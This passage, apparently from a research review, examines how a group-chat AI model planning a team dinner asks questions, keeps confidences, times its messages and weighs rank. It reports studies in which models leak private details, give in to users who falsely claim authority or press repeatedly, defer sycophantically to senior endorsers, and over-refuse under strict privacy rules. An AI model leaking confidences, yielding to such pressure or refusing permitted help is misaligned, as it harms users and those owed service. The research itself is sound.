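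Ana may also ask directly what happened to the bistro. *Trilemma* (2026), a paper on how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, includes a strict instruction for such cases. Under it, nobody should be able to work out an employee's private views from an agent's posts, including from the reasons it gives and "what you conspicuously avoid". An agent following this instruction would reveal too much even by saying "personal" or "a colleague".

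The assistant has few good replies left. "The bistro was full" is a lie that Ana can expose with one phone call. "The canteen is cheaper" is true, but if Ana offers to pay the difference, the assistant needs another excuse. A standing rule would work better, such as never giving reasons for a booking after it has asked people privately. If the assistant follows this rule even when nobody objected, Ana can't infer anything about Dev from its refusal to explain. But then she can't check whether the assistant made a mistake.

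### Showing that a private message exists

*AI Multi-Agent Interoperability Extension for Managing Multiparty Conversations* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol in which a program that relays messages would deliver a private message only to its named recipients. Everyone else would learn that someone had sent a message, but not what it said. In one example, a man is ordering flowers and a payment agent privately asks him for a security code. The florist's agent already knows he is paying, so a notice about this message would reveal nothing new.

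If Ben saw a notice that the assistant had messaged Dev about the dinner, and the assistant then booked the canteen, he could infer a lot. But hiding private messages completely can lead to complaints about secrecy, as it did in the 2022 chat experiment by Do and colleagues. The assistant could instead tell the team once that it sometimes checks details with people privately before booking, without saying who it asks or when.

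### Anonymous summaries and a shared proxy

An assistant can also collect views in private and present them to the group without names. For *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups*, Agarwal, Shahid and Vashistha (2024) interviewed 21 WhatsApp users in India about this idea. The interviewees saw a mock-up chat in which someone forwards a false claim that all vaccinated people will die within two years. An agent then asks each member for an opinion by direct message and posts an anonymous summary for the group to discuss.

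The interviewees preferred anonymity because it would help them avoid confrontations with other members. They also thought such an agent could disrupt the group's relationships and would be pointless in groups where everyone already agrees. They were reacting to a mock-up, so the study shows their preferences but not whether they would have answered more frankly.

An anonymous summary suits opinions better than personal needs. If it includes "one person finds the bistro too noisy", the team can consider the complaint without knowing who made it, but "one person can't manage stairs" could lead everyone to try to work out who that is.

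*Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that speaks for people instead of summarising their views. Four people sit together wearing mixed-reality headsets and see a virtual character called Bob at the table. To make a point through Bob, a participant privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, then picks a topic and one of three points drafted by a language model. The system rewords the point to fit the conversation. Bob waits for a pause and says it as if it were his own, without naming the person who chose it.

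Sixteen students in four groups used Bob in one discussion and an anonymous text board in another. Eight said they had used Bob for something they didn't say aloud, and three said the same of the board, but the difference could be due to chance. Bob spoke 13 times, and four times somebody took up the point within 20 seconds. Shen and colleagues saw no comparable discussion after the six posts on the board.

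Only five people used Bob, but one who said almost nothing aloud still got a question to the group. Another worried that someone else might take credit for a good idea. Dev probably wouldn't want credit for pointing out the stairs, though Ben might want it for finding a better restaurant.

Shen and colleagues say they aimed for lower exposure, not anonymity, because the others might guess who wrote a point by noticing who wasn't speaking. A text chat removes that clue, since nobody can see who is messaging the assistant. The assistant could suggest a place without stairs as its own idea, and the team could discuss it without Dev having to defend it. The students knew that Bob's points came from one of them, and a team should likewise know that the assistant sometimes passes on points without saying whose they are.

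### Whether assistants keep confidences

These methods depend on the assistant not revealing Dev's answer in something it writes later. Most language models learn from conversations with a single user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives this as one reason they leak one person's information in a reply to someone else, because their training doesn't teach them to track who may know what.

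*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 562 simulated workplace chats. In each, an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes on that person's preferences and private circumstances, such as a health condition. A colleague asks an ordinary question, for instance about scheduling. A good answer takes account of what the employee can do but doesn't reveal why. Another language model judges whether the answer reveals the private information, directly or by strong implication.

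Most models leaked more in a group than to one person, even when their instructions said who shouldn't learn the secret. GPT-5.5's rate was 14.2% when it answered a single colleague and 26.7% in a group. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.9% to 23.5%. Without that instruction, both leaked much more often in groups. Ruzzetti and colleagues then tried other instructions for protecting privacy. They counted an answer as useful if it took account of at least one relevant preference or constraint:

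| Privacy instructions | GPT-5.5: leaks | GPT-5.5: useful answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro: leaks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 82.0% | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| Check privacy step by step | 12.9% | 71.9% | 17.9% | 73.7% |
| Strictest general instructions | 9.3% | 65.8% | 9.2% | 65.8% |

The strictest instructions prevented most leaks but also made both models less useful. For example, an assistant that ignored Dev's reply to protect his privacy would book the bistro.

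Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was taking part and who should learn the secret. Small Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation. Frontier models had answered all of these questions correctly in many of the chats where they leaked the secret, so better records of who may know what wouldn't be enough to prevent leaks.

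*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as gatekeepers for records such as a salary database. Some simulated users had permission to see the records, and others tried to trick the model, for example by claiming authority they didn't have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who had permission. On the same measures, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 98.1 and 92.9.

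Privacy scores tended to fall as the conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so an assistant that deflects Ana's first question about the bistro may give in if she keeps asking. The salary test is also easier in one respect, because it has an explicit policy on who may see each record, while a team rarely writes down that its manager may choose the restaurant but not see the reply about Dev's knee.

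Dev may later want the assistant to forget his answer. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether agents with a shared memory follow access limits and delete information when they should. It finds current designs "brittle" in realistic use.

An assistant could also expose Dev through the booking, even if it passed a test of what it writes. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), which tests speech models, counts hints and partial identification as leaks, but these are still things the model says rather than actions such as making a booking.

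A developer could reduce the risk by separating the two conversations. The assistant that messages Dev would pass only "ground floor" to the one that writes in the shared chat. The second assistant couldn't reveal a name or a bad knee it had never read about, even if Ana asked repeatedly.

### Private and public messages in a hiring task

Private messages may also affect how well a group shares what it knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone saw four of them, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information favoured a different candidate. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because the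 group can identify the best option only by combining what its members know.

The groups discussed the candidates in a text chat for at least five minutes, then voted. Members earned a bonus if all three chose the right candidate. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had a GPT-5 facilitator that messaged members individually, and a third had one that wrote to the whole group. When someone posted, the facilitator scored how helpful a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a counterargument would be. It sent the highest-scoring message if the score was above 70 out of 100.

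The facilitator didn't know the ratings, but its instructions listed the kinds of information people held, such as teaching or funding. The list covered all three members in the public version but only the recipient in the private version. An assistant in a real team would have to work out for itself who held what information.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
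| Groups that all voted for the right candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Facts about that candidate disclosed, out of the six that only one member had | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Participants who saw a summary | – | 98% | 100% |
| Participants who saw a counterargument | – | 56% | 76% |
| Participants who saw a nudge | – | 22% | 59% |

The improvement in decisions is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Private and public messages tied, but with 46 groups each, either form could really be better by up to about 20 percentage points. Groups with public messages disclosed significantly more facts than groups without a facilitator, and groups with private messages didn't, but the difference in disclosure between the two forms could also be due to chance.

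Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people make better use of what the group had already disclosed. When all three members had enough information to identify the right candidate, 10 of 12 groups with private messages chose that person, compared with 13 of 19 with public messages and 9 of 15 with no facilitator, but these numbers are too small to settle whether private messages helped. Groups with private messages also repeated facts that everyone already had about half as often as groups without a facilitator, after adjusting for how much they discussed.

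Participants preferred the public facilitator, rating it higher on all eight questions and significantly higher on seven. The largest difference, 0.56 points out of 5, was in how much it felt like a collaborator. Some participants who got private messages disliked that each member received something different.

Of the three messages, the nudge is the closest to a clarifying question, but only 22% of people in the private groups received a nudge. Nearly everyone saw a summary, so the summaries could account for most of the improvement. The experiment doesn't show how much the nudges contributed, or whether questions alone would have helped.

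### Why the two experiments differ

Córdova and colleagues cite the 2022 experiment by Do and colleagues as evidence that private nudges work better than public ones, but their own results are less favourable to private messages. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because in the 2022 experiment, private messages that addressed a participant by name beat public messages to the whole group only on participants' ratings.

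The content of the messages probably explains much of the remaining difference. The 2022 bot criticised people for writing too little, whereas the GPT-5 facilitator was told to send a brief, friendly nudge about information that a member might have overlooked. The facilitator's public nudges also named the person, the form that did worst in 2022, yet participation was about equally balanced with and without it. The ratings may reflect the summaries more than the nudges, and a summary is more useful when everyone has read the same one.

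The tasks also differed. A group can write a good slogan without hearing from everyone, but in the hiring task it needed facts from different members. If the facilitator publicly reminds one person about teaching records, the other two learn that the group is missing something and can ask about it themselves. Members also earned the bonus only if they agreed, which gave them a reason to want to see the same messages.

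Neither experiment required people to reveal anything as personal as a bad knee. One used information about a fictional candidate's teaching record, and in the other, Córdova and colleagues didn't ask how embarrassing the messages were. In both experiments, a contribution helped the group only if it appeared in the shared chat. Neither tested a question like the one about the stairs, where Dev's reply can improve the booking even if his colleagues never read it.

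## When to ask, and how to tell whether the question was answered

The assistant has to choose when to ask, whether it asks in public or in private. If it asks about the bistro's invoices as soon as Ana requests a booking, it may interrupt Ben while he is typing the answer. If it waits until the afternoon, the team may already have settled on a restaurant, or another customer may have taken the table.

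### What waiting is worth

If someone volunteers the answer while the assistant waits, the assistant doesn't have to interrupt anyone. Suppose Ben knows whether the bistro sends invoices and will answer truthfully, so his answer is worth 2.8, as Dev's was for the stairs. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, asking now is worth 2.3. Suppose also that waiting an hour carries a 5% chance of losing the bistro's table, and that the assistant will ask Ben after the hour if nobody has mentioned the invoice. Waiting is then better if the chance that someone mentions it unprompted in that hour is more than about 24%.

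Waiting can avoid a larger penalty when the question is harder on people. With the earlier penalty of 1.34 for asking Dev about stairs in front of Ana, the threshold falls to about 6%. But Dev may well be less than 6% likely to bring up his trouble with stairs. Waiting also gives Ana time to write that she loves the bistro. In the earlier example, her message raised Dev's concealment rate in the shared chat from 40% to 65% and reduced the value of his answer from 0.88 to zero. So the assistant can often wait before asking about the invoice, but it should ask Dev about stairs before anyone has stated a view, preferably in private.

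### How existing systems decide to speak

The simplest systems speak only when someone mentions them. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) contrasts these with systems that speak at fixed intervals and with its own facilitator, which can step in at any time. A mention is often a good moment for a clarifying question. When Ana writes "@assistant, book us a table", she expects a reply, and nobody has chosen a restaurant yet. But the assistant may not know what it needs to ask until later, for instance when Ben suggests the bistro.

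MUCA, the early framework for group assistants, used a language model to decide after every three messages whether to speak. Shen and colleagues object that checking at fixed intervals uses a lot of computation and can make an assistant speak late or miss the chance to speak. In their system, GroupGPT, the small model reviews the last 20 messages each time a new one arrives and decides whether to speak.

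They tested this decision on 500 of the 2,500 chat segments in their dataset, MUIR:

| Who or what decided | Correct choices between speaking and staying silent |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| Random guesses | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, trained on MUIR | 83.4% |
| People | 86.4% |

GPT-4o's poor score may reflect the labels as much as the model. Shen and colleagues deliberately favoured speaking when they labelled the segments, to avoid missed opportunities. They suggest that large models did badly because these models speak less readily. If the random guesses were spread evenly over the six possible actions, speaking was the right choice in about 64% of the segments. Speaking that often may suit a chatty companion, but an assistant that only has to book a table should probably speak less.

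People who used GroupGPT rated its timing 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for a version without the small model.

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes a system that forms private thoughts throughout the conversation, estimates how motivated it is to express them, and looks for the right moment to speak. Earlier systems mostly tried to predict who would speak next. According to *Interacting with Thoughtful AI* (2025), participants preferred the new method to such a system in 82% of conversations. They judged qualities such as coherence and well-timed turns, so the result doesn't show whether the method would help an assistant obtain a missing fact. For a clarifying question, the motivation to speak could be the value of the answer minus the burden of asking.

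*ProACT* (2026) describes a system that speaks only when it detects a breakdown in the group's collaboration. In tests on real and synthetic group conversations with five language models, the system interrupted less and intervened more appropriately than the same model responding directly, whichever model it used. The gains were largest late in conversations and in social planning, such as organizing a team dinner. However, a missing fact doesn't always cause a visible breakdown. If Ana, Ben and Chloe agree on the bistro and Dev writes nothing, the conversation looks fine even though the group may still need information from Dev.

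The system in *Jarvis* (2026) follows a spoken meeting and can consult a document that the participants shared beforehand. If they miss or misstate a fact, it gives them a few turns to correct themselves before it speaks. In synthetic conversations, it stayed silent 97% of the time when the group resolved the problem. Jarvis has an easier task in one respect, because it can look up the right answer in the document. The dinner assistant could also wait a few messages, but it would have to recognise an answer it doesn't already know.

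### Asking needlessly and failing to ask

An assistant can err by asking about something the group has already settled or by staying silent when it still needs an answer. With the invoice figures, a needless question loses 0.5 and a missed one loses 2.3. If the assistant can't wait any longer, it should therefore ask when the chance that it still needs the answer is above 18%. If the penalty is 1.34, that threshold rises to 48%.

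If the assistant prompts Chloe for an answer that Ben has, she has to say she doesn't know, and Ben may assume the question doesn't concern him. If Ben has already answered and the assistant reminds him anyway, he may conclude that it doesn't read his messages.

### Recognising an answer

Suppose the assistant asks Ben about the invoice just as Ana asks him whether seven o'clock suits him, and Ben writes "yes". The assistant has to work out whom Ben was addressing before it can tell whether he answered its question. Researchers call this task *addressee recognition*.

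They have mostly measured this on recordings of spoken conversation:

| Recordings | Who or what judged | Correct | Score for always giving one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Japanese discussions, 387 turns | GPT-4o | 80.9% | 80.6% ("anyone") |
| Two English meetings, 347 utterances | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 28.4% ("group") |
| The same two meetings | People | 66.6% | 28.4% ("group") |
| 29 English meetings and conversations, 9,498 utterances | Best models | 55–56% | 47.2% ("group") |

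The first row comes from *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2025). In early 2025, they gave GPT-4o transcripts of three people discussing topics such as which city could replace Tokyo as Japan's capital. The model had to identify whom the speaker was inviting to talk next, or answer that anyone could. It recognised only nine of the 75 turns in which the speaker picked out a particular person. One of those it recognised was a question that included the person's name, but it missed a question about Nagoya directed at someone who was about to recommend that city. This is another reason for an assistant to use names in its questions.

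*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on the AMI corpus, which includes recordings of four people acting as a design team. The judges could use only what had happened so far in the meeting. People did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though all 12 were non-native English speakers. On a larger set of ten meetings, Gemini scored 55.7%, slightly below the 56.4% scored by a much simpler program trained for the task.

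Earlier conversation helped Gemini far more than audio or video did. Its score on the two meetings dropped from 61.4% to 38.3% when Fukuda and colleagues removed the earlier conversation, but only to 59.6% when they removed the audio and video. A text assistant therefore loses little by not seeing faces, but it should read well beyond the last message. Qwen3-14B, a text-only model in the same study, kept improving until it had about 40 earlier utterances.

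The last row of the table is from *BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026), which tested an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 17 AMI meetings and 12 EasyCom sessions. The EasyCom sessions were recorded with augmented-reality glasses in a noisy restaurant setting. Showing the larger model which direction a voice came from made it much better at identifying the speaker, but raised its score for identifying the addressee by only about two points. *BEARING* includes all ten meetings from the larger set that Fukuda and colleagues used, so the two studies partly repeat the same test.

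The main difficulty was telling whether a speaker meant one person or everyone. Programs that used wording, turn-taking and where people were looking got this right only 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a speaker meant one person, a simple rule identified that person 79% of the time.

People also disagree about who is being addressed. In *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Mori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled 3,078 turns in Japanese discussions. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mori and colleagues argue that addressing someone is a matter of degree. In one exchange about a trip to Tokyo, C asked what they were supposed to do there, and B asked whether they had planned anything. A looked at C and said "Shopping", which answered both questions. Two annotators decided A was addressing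 C, while the third chose everyone.

The next person to speak may not be the one the speaker addressed. In Mori and colleagues' fitted model, a typical listener whom the speaker hadn't addressed spoke next about 32% of the time, compared with about 58% for one whom the speaker had fully addressed, either alone or together with the other listener. An assistant that treats the next message as the reply to its question will therefore make many mistakes.

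The assistant's task should be easier than these tests because it knows what it asked and only has to judge whether a message answers that question. It can also ask people to reply in a thread, which separates Ben's "yes" to the assistant from his "yes" to Ana. None of these studies measured how well a system recognises answers to its own questions, and none tested a current frontier model, so their scores are a poor guide to how often the dinner assistant would make mistakes.

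To tell whether its question was answered, the assistant should check whether it now knows enough to book, not whom the message addresses. If Ben writes "Ana, I've still got the bistro's invoice from March", he has answered the assistant even though he is addressing Ana. A reply like "@assistant, let me check" is addressed to the assistant but doesn't answer its question.

When the assistant isn't sure whether a reply answered its question, a quick check is often worthwhile. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Ben's "yes" was about the invoice. If it was, the bistro sends invoices. If it wasn't, there is still a 70% chance that the bistro does. The overall chance is 88%, which is high enough to book the bistro, and the expected value of booking is 7.6. But the assistant could first write, "Thanks, Ben. So the bistro does send invoices?" A truthful reply would raise the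 expected value to 9.52, so the check is worth 1.92 before subtracting the small burden of a second question.

### When nobody replies

If Ben doesn't reply, he may not have seen the question, may not know the answer, or may not want to give it. How long he has been silent helps the assistant decide whether to keep waiting. Suppose he eventually replies to 80% of questions addressed to him by name, with half of those replies arriving within an hour and 90% within four hours. After an hour of silence, the chance that he will reply is 67%, and after four hours it falls to 29%.

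A person's silence may be weak evidence about what they know. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben knows about the invoice, and asks him by name. If Ben answers 80% of such questions when he knows the answer and never replies when he doesn't, his silence lowers that chance to 17%. But if he is just as likely to reply "no idea" when he doesn't know, the chance stays at 50%. The assistant therefore shouldn't record that Ben doesn't know just because he didn't reply, since he may have been in a meeting.

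The following procedure is for a routine question that the assistant first asked the whole group. It is an untested proposal based on evidence about naming people, wording questions and asking in private.

1. Wait until most replies would normally have arrived, or until waiting any longer would put the booking at risk. Don't insist on hearing from everyone. On the earlier figures, four named people all reply the first time only 41% of the time, so an assistant that required this would get stuck more often than not.
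2. Rephrase the question to the group once, in a way that points to whoever can answer it, such as "Who paid for the last bistro dinner?"
3. Name the person most likely to have the answer, in case diffusion of responsibility has kept everyone quiet, and invite others to help if that person can't.
4. Send that person a direct message if they still haven't replied. They may have missed the question, or not want to admit in front of Ana that they have forgotten.
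5. If there is still no answer, proceed on an assumption, and tell the group what it is while they can still correct it.

For a sensitive question, such as one about health, the assistant should start with a direct message. If it has already asked the group and nobody has replied, it shouldn't name someone in the shared chat, because that would reveal whom it suspects. When a deadline is close, it can skip these steps and proceed on an assumption.

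Which assumption it announces matters a great deal. Suppose only one person knows whether the bistro sends invoices, and that person is equally likely to speak up whether the answer is yes or no. As before, the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that it does. These are the expected values if the bistro's table is still available when the assistant makes the booking:

| Announcement | If that person speaks up a third of the time | If that person speaks up 80% of the time |
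|---|---|---|
| "I'll book the bistro unless someone tells me it doesn't send invoices." | 5.60 | 7.84 |
| "I'll book the canteen unless someone tells me the bistro sends invoices." | 6.93 | 8.24 |

Booking the canteen without announcing anything is worth 6, so the first announcement can be worse than not asking for corrections. The second announcement does better because the safer booking is made if nobody replies.

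When the question is about stairs, announcing the canteen also spares Dev from objecting to a plan in front of Ana. But the assistant shouldn't add "unless everyone can manage stairs", because Ben might answer for Dev.

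## Rank and the order in which people are asked

When the assistant asks several people in the shared chat, the order determines whose answers the others read before writing their own. On the earlier figures, Dev's answer about stairs is worth 0.88 if he gives it before Ana praises the bistro and nothing afterwards. Ben's agreement is also less informative after Ana's praise, for the same reason that Chloe's "bistro for me too" was weak evidence of what she wanted.

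Even if Ana is asked last, Dev knows she will read what he writes, so his answer is still worth much more in a direct message (2.32) than at the top of the chat.

### When people ignore what they know

Order matters even among people who feel no pressure to conform. Suppose the assistant asks whether the bistro will be quiet enough for a conversation on Thursday. Each person has an impression from past visits that is right two-thirds of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Beforehand, the chance that it will be quiet is 50%. Everyone reads the earlier answers and then gives an honest best guess:

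| Person, in order | Own impression | Chance of quiet, from earlier answers | Chance after adding own impression | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Quiet | 50% | 67% | "Quiet" |
| Ben | Quiet | 67% | 80% | "Quiet" |
| Dev | Noisy | 80% | 67% | "Quiet" |
| Chloe | Noisy | 80% | 67% | "Quiet" |

Dev is right to write "quiet", because two people's impressions of a quiet restaurant outweigh his own impression of a noisy one. Chloe realises that he would have written "quiet" whatever he remembered, so she learns nothing from his answer and writes "quiet" for the same reason he did. This is an *information cascade*, in which people sensibly ignore what they know because of what others have already said. If Dev and Chloe had gone first, all four would have written "noisy".

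The four impressions are evenly split, so the chance that the bistro will be quiet is 50%. An assistant that recognises the cascade will estimate 80%, and one that treats the four answers as independent will estimate 94%.

In a group of four, the assistant's best guess is right 74% of the time whether people answer in turn or independently, because the two missing impressions could at most cancel the first two. Answering in turn reduces accuracy more in larger groups. With 21 people, the best guess is right about 80% of the time, compared with 94% if they answer independently.

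### Who should speak first

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, asked whether a better speaking order could prevent this loss when some people are better informed than others. In their model, each expert speaks once, in front of the others, about which of two possibilities is true. Each has one piece of evidence, and everyone knows how often each expert's evidence is right. The experts care only about looking well informed once the truth comes out, and they know no more about their own ability than the others do.

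Let q be the chance that the bistro will be quiet, given everything said so far, and let r be how often the next speaker's evidence is right. In the most informative outcome of the model, that person reveals the evidence only if

1 − r ≤ q ≤ r

Someone who is right 65% of the time will therefore contradict the group while it is 60% sure, but not once it is 70% sure. When the group's confidence exceeds the speaker's accuracy, the speaker's contrary evidence is probably wrong, and the speaker doesn't want to look mistaken.

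Whether the least expert person should go first depends on the group. These invented cases follow the model's rule:

| How often each person is right | Chance of quiet beforehand | Correct if the most expert goes first | Correct if the least expert goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 75%, Ben 70%, Chloe 65% | 50% | 75% | 78.5% |
| Ana 90%, Ben 70%, Chloe 65% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Ana 75%, Chloe 65% | 70% | 78.5% | 75% |

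In the first case, Ben's and Chloe's evidence together outweighs Ana's, but neither dares to contradict her alone, so the group hears only her evidence. In the second case, Ana's evidence is so good that the other two couldn't change the decision even if they agreed with each other, so the three can be asked in any order.

In the third case, Chloe can't usefully go first because the starting belief is already stronger than her evidence. If Ana goes first and says "noisy", the chance of quiet falls to 44%, and Chloe can then speak freely. The assistant will often face this case because it usually starts with some idea of the answer. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a master's thesis on a similar model with two experts, finds that it is generally better for the more expert one to speak first, and better still to let them choose when to speak.

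Strictly ascending order can also fail when nobody has a view beforehand. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with four experts who are right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. If the two weakest both say "quiet", the group is 75% sure, so the third expert repeats "quiet" whatever their evidence. If the best expert then says "noisy", the group follows, even though the third expert's evidence might have made "quiet" the more likely answer. Moving the third expert to the end solves the problem. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no order brings out all the useful evidence, and replacing a member with someone better informed can make the decision worse.

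The assistant can send the question to everyone in private and read the answers together, which a committee meeting often can't do. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this recovers all the useful evidence in their basic model if the starting belief is even. If that belief leans strongly one way, they suggest having a few people speak openly first, then collecting the other answers simultaneously once opinion is closer to even.

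The problem may be smaller for a team dinner than the model suggests. The model's experts don't care what the group decides, whereas Dev has to sit in the restaurant the team picks. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that someone who cares only about the decision, and wants the same thing as the person making it, would always tell the truth. The model also ranks people by how well informed they are, which may have little to do with their jobs. If the team wrongly believes that Ana knows restaurants best, people with better opinions can end up keeping quiet because of hers.

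### Courts that start with the junior member

In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about the year 200, judges in monetary cases give their opinions starting with the greatest among them, but in capital cases they start "from the side, where the least significant judges sit" (*Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 4 Mishnah 2*). According to the Sacred Texts translation of the Tosefta, a companion collection, this keeps the junior judges from basing their opinions on those of others.

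The size of the court, as well as the seriousness of a death sentence, may help justify the difference. Danby's *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919) gives three judges for a non-capital case and 23 for a capital one. If three equally informed judges start with no view either way, speaking in turn can't change the majority, since only the last might follow the others, and only when those two already agree. In a court of 23, if the first two agree, the other 21 might follow them instead of giving their own opinions.

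According to Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36*, the Tosefta also counts a teacher and student as one vote in capital cases because the teacher influences the student. In the earlier example, Ana's answer similarly added nothing to Ben's because she knew only what he had told her.

In British courts martial, serving members also vote on each charge in ascending order of rank and seniority, under the rule *Deliberation on findings*. *The Court Martial and the Summary Appeal Court Guidance* (2023), from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, applies the same order to sentencing, where the judge votes last. It also forbids anyone to consider a member's performance on the court when judging their suitability for promotion, which removes one reason to please a superior. However, the senior officer chairs the discussion before the verdict, so a junior member may know that officer's opinion before voting.

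In the chapter *Findings* of an older US Army manual, members give their views in inverse order of rank, without announcing how they will vote, and then vote by secret written ballot. The U.S. Code's *Art. 51. Voting and rulings* also requires a secret ballot and has the junior member count the votes. In *Opinion of the Court*, a US military appeal court reasons that the secret ballot limits the influence of rank because junior members don't know how senior ones have voted.

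These rules reflect courts' concern about rank, but they aren't evidence that starting with the junior member leads to better verdicts. In the line experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, students copied far fewer errors after writing down their own answers, a result that supports a written ballot more directly than it supports any speaking order. With a ballot, Chloe also doesn't have to guess in public what her manager wants to hear.

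### Knowing and deciding

The assistant might ask Ana a question because she is likely to know the answer or because she has the right to decide it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes authority in terms of the operations someone may perform, the binding decisions they may make, and the resources these apply to. By this definition, Ana has authority over the team's budget but not over whether Dev's knee hurts.

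| Question | Can Ana settle it by virtue of her job? | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| How much may the dinner cost? | Yes | Ana |
| Does the bistro send invoices? | No, though she may know | Whoever paid last time |
| Can Dev climb stairs? | No | Dev |
| May the assistant tell the team about Dev's knee? | No | Dev |
| Which restaurant, if the team can't agree? | Yes, if choosing is part of her role | Ana, after the others |

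Ana can settle which restaurant the assistant books by ordering it to book the bistro, but if Dev can't climb stairs, he still couldn't get to the table.

Treating Ana's rank as evidence of what she knows can be worse than asking nobody. Suppose she guesses correctly about Dev only 60% of the time, but the assistant assumes 95% because she manages him. If she writes "he'll be fine", the assistant will book the bistro when it should book the canteen. The booking is then 0.24 worse on average than if it hadn't asked, as in the earlier case where it mistook Ben's guess for Dev's own answer. Dev is also unlikely to correct the mistake, because he would have to tell his manager she is wrong about his health. She may know less about it than Ben does, since Dev has more reason to hide a health problem from her.

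Even when Ana has the right to decide, her approval has limits. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects other people, examines which person the assistant represents, whether an approval is valid for that person, and whether the action stays within the scope of the approval. If Ana approves wine for this dinner, the assistant shouldn't order it next month without asking again. The review doesn't cover conflicts among several people represented by the same assistant, leaving these to future work.

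An assistant can also consult a manager too readily. *DiscernBench* (2026) instructs an agent that evaluates workplace requests to recommend passing a request upwards only if it needs higher review or approval. If complying would be wrong but the person handling the request can resolve the matter, the agent should recommend refusing instead. By the same reasoning, if Ben asks the assistant to reveal why Dev wants the ground floor, it should say no without asking Ana, who would learn about the problem from the question.

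### How language models treat rank

Tests suggest that language models could easily give Ana's opinion too much weight. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models answered mathematical, legal and medical questions after seeing an answer that someone had endorsed. Correct endorsements improved the models' accuracy more when the endorser's stated expertise was higher. Wrong endorsements also changed more answers when they came from experts, and they made the models more confident in their mistakes.

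Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found the same gradation in three small open models that received wrong hints about medical questions. They also found that the model's representation of the correct answer faded in one late layer, and faded more when the hint came from a higher authority. Having the models reason step by step only partly reversed this.

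Some deference to expertise makes sense, since a physician is more likely than a student to be right about medicine. But a developer can't assume that a model will give an expert's opinion less weight on subjects outside their expertise. As a precaution, the developer can remove job titles when the model weighs factual answers and restore them when a task requires someone's permission.

If the respondents are AI agents, rank can also affect their answers. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) paired two identical copies of GPT-4.1-nano and called one a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". This created a 35-point gap in how often they deferred to each other, which didn't appear when they had equal status. The labels combined rank with expertise, so the result doesn't show which caused the gap. Differences in real ability had much larger effects. When the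 weaker of two models got the senior label, both deferred about 75% of the time, so the label failed to create a hierarchy. An assistant that consults colleagues' agents could avoid the problem by collecting each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers.

The tests by Yang and colleagues, described earlier for their results on privacy, also cover users with unequal authority. In one task, people give a model conflicting instructions. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue. The model has to choose which instructions to follow, according to rank and the company's overall goals. In another task, it has to arrange a meeting, and some attendees haven't said when they are free. The first score below reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected instructions, so the two columns aren't directly comparable:

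| Model | Choosing which instructions to follow (out of 100) | Meetings arranged successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 22.9% |

The meeting task is better evidence of whom a model consults, because every required attendee counts equally and the model must ask for missing information. Yang and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B, an older model, often settled on a time before asking everyone, and once declared agreement despite a participant's explicit conflict. Even GLM-5.3 succeeded less often when people initially disclosed only part of their availability (75.0%) than when they disclosed all of it (85.2%). But some failures came from ignoring what people had already said, so these rates don't measure how often models failed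 to ask the right person. Neither task tests whether a model would ask a manager about something that only a junior colleague knows.

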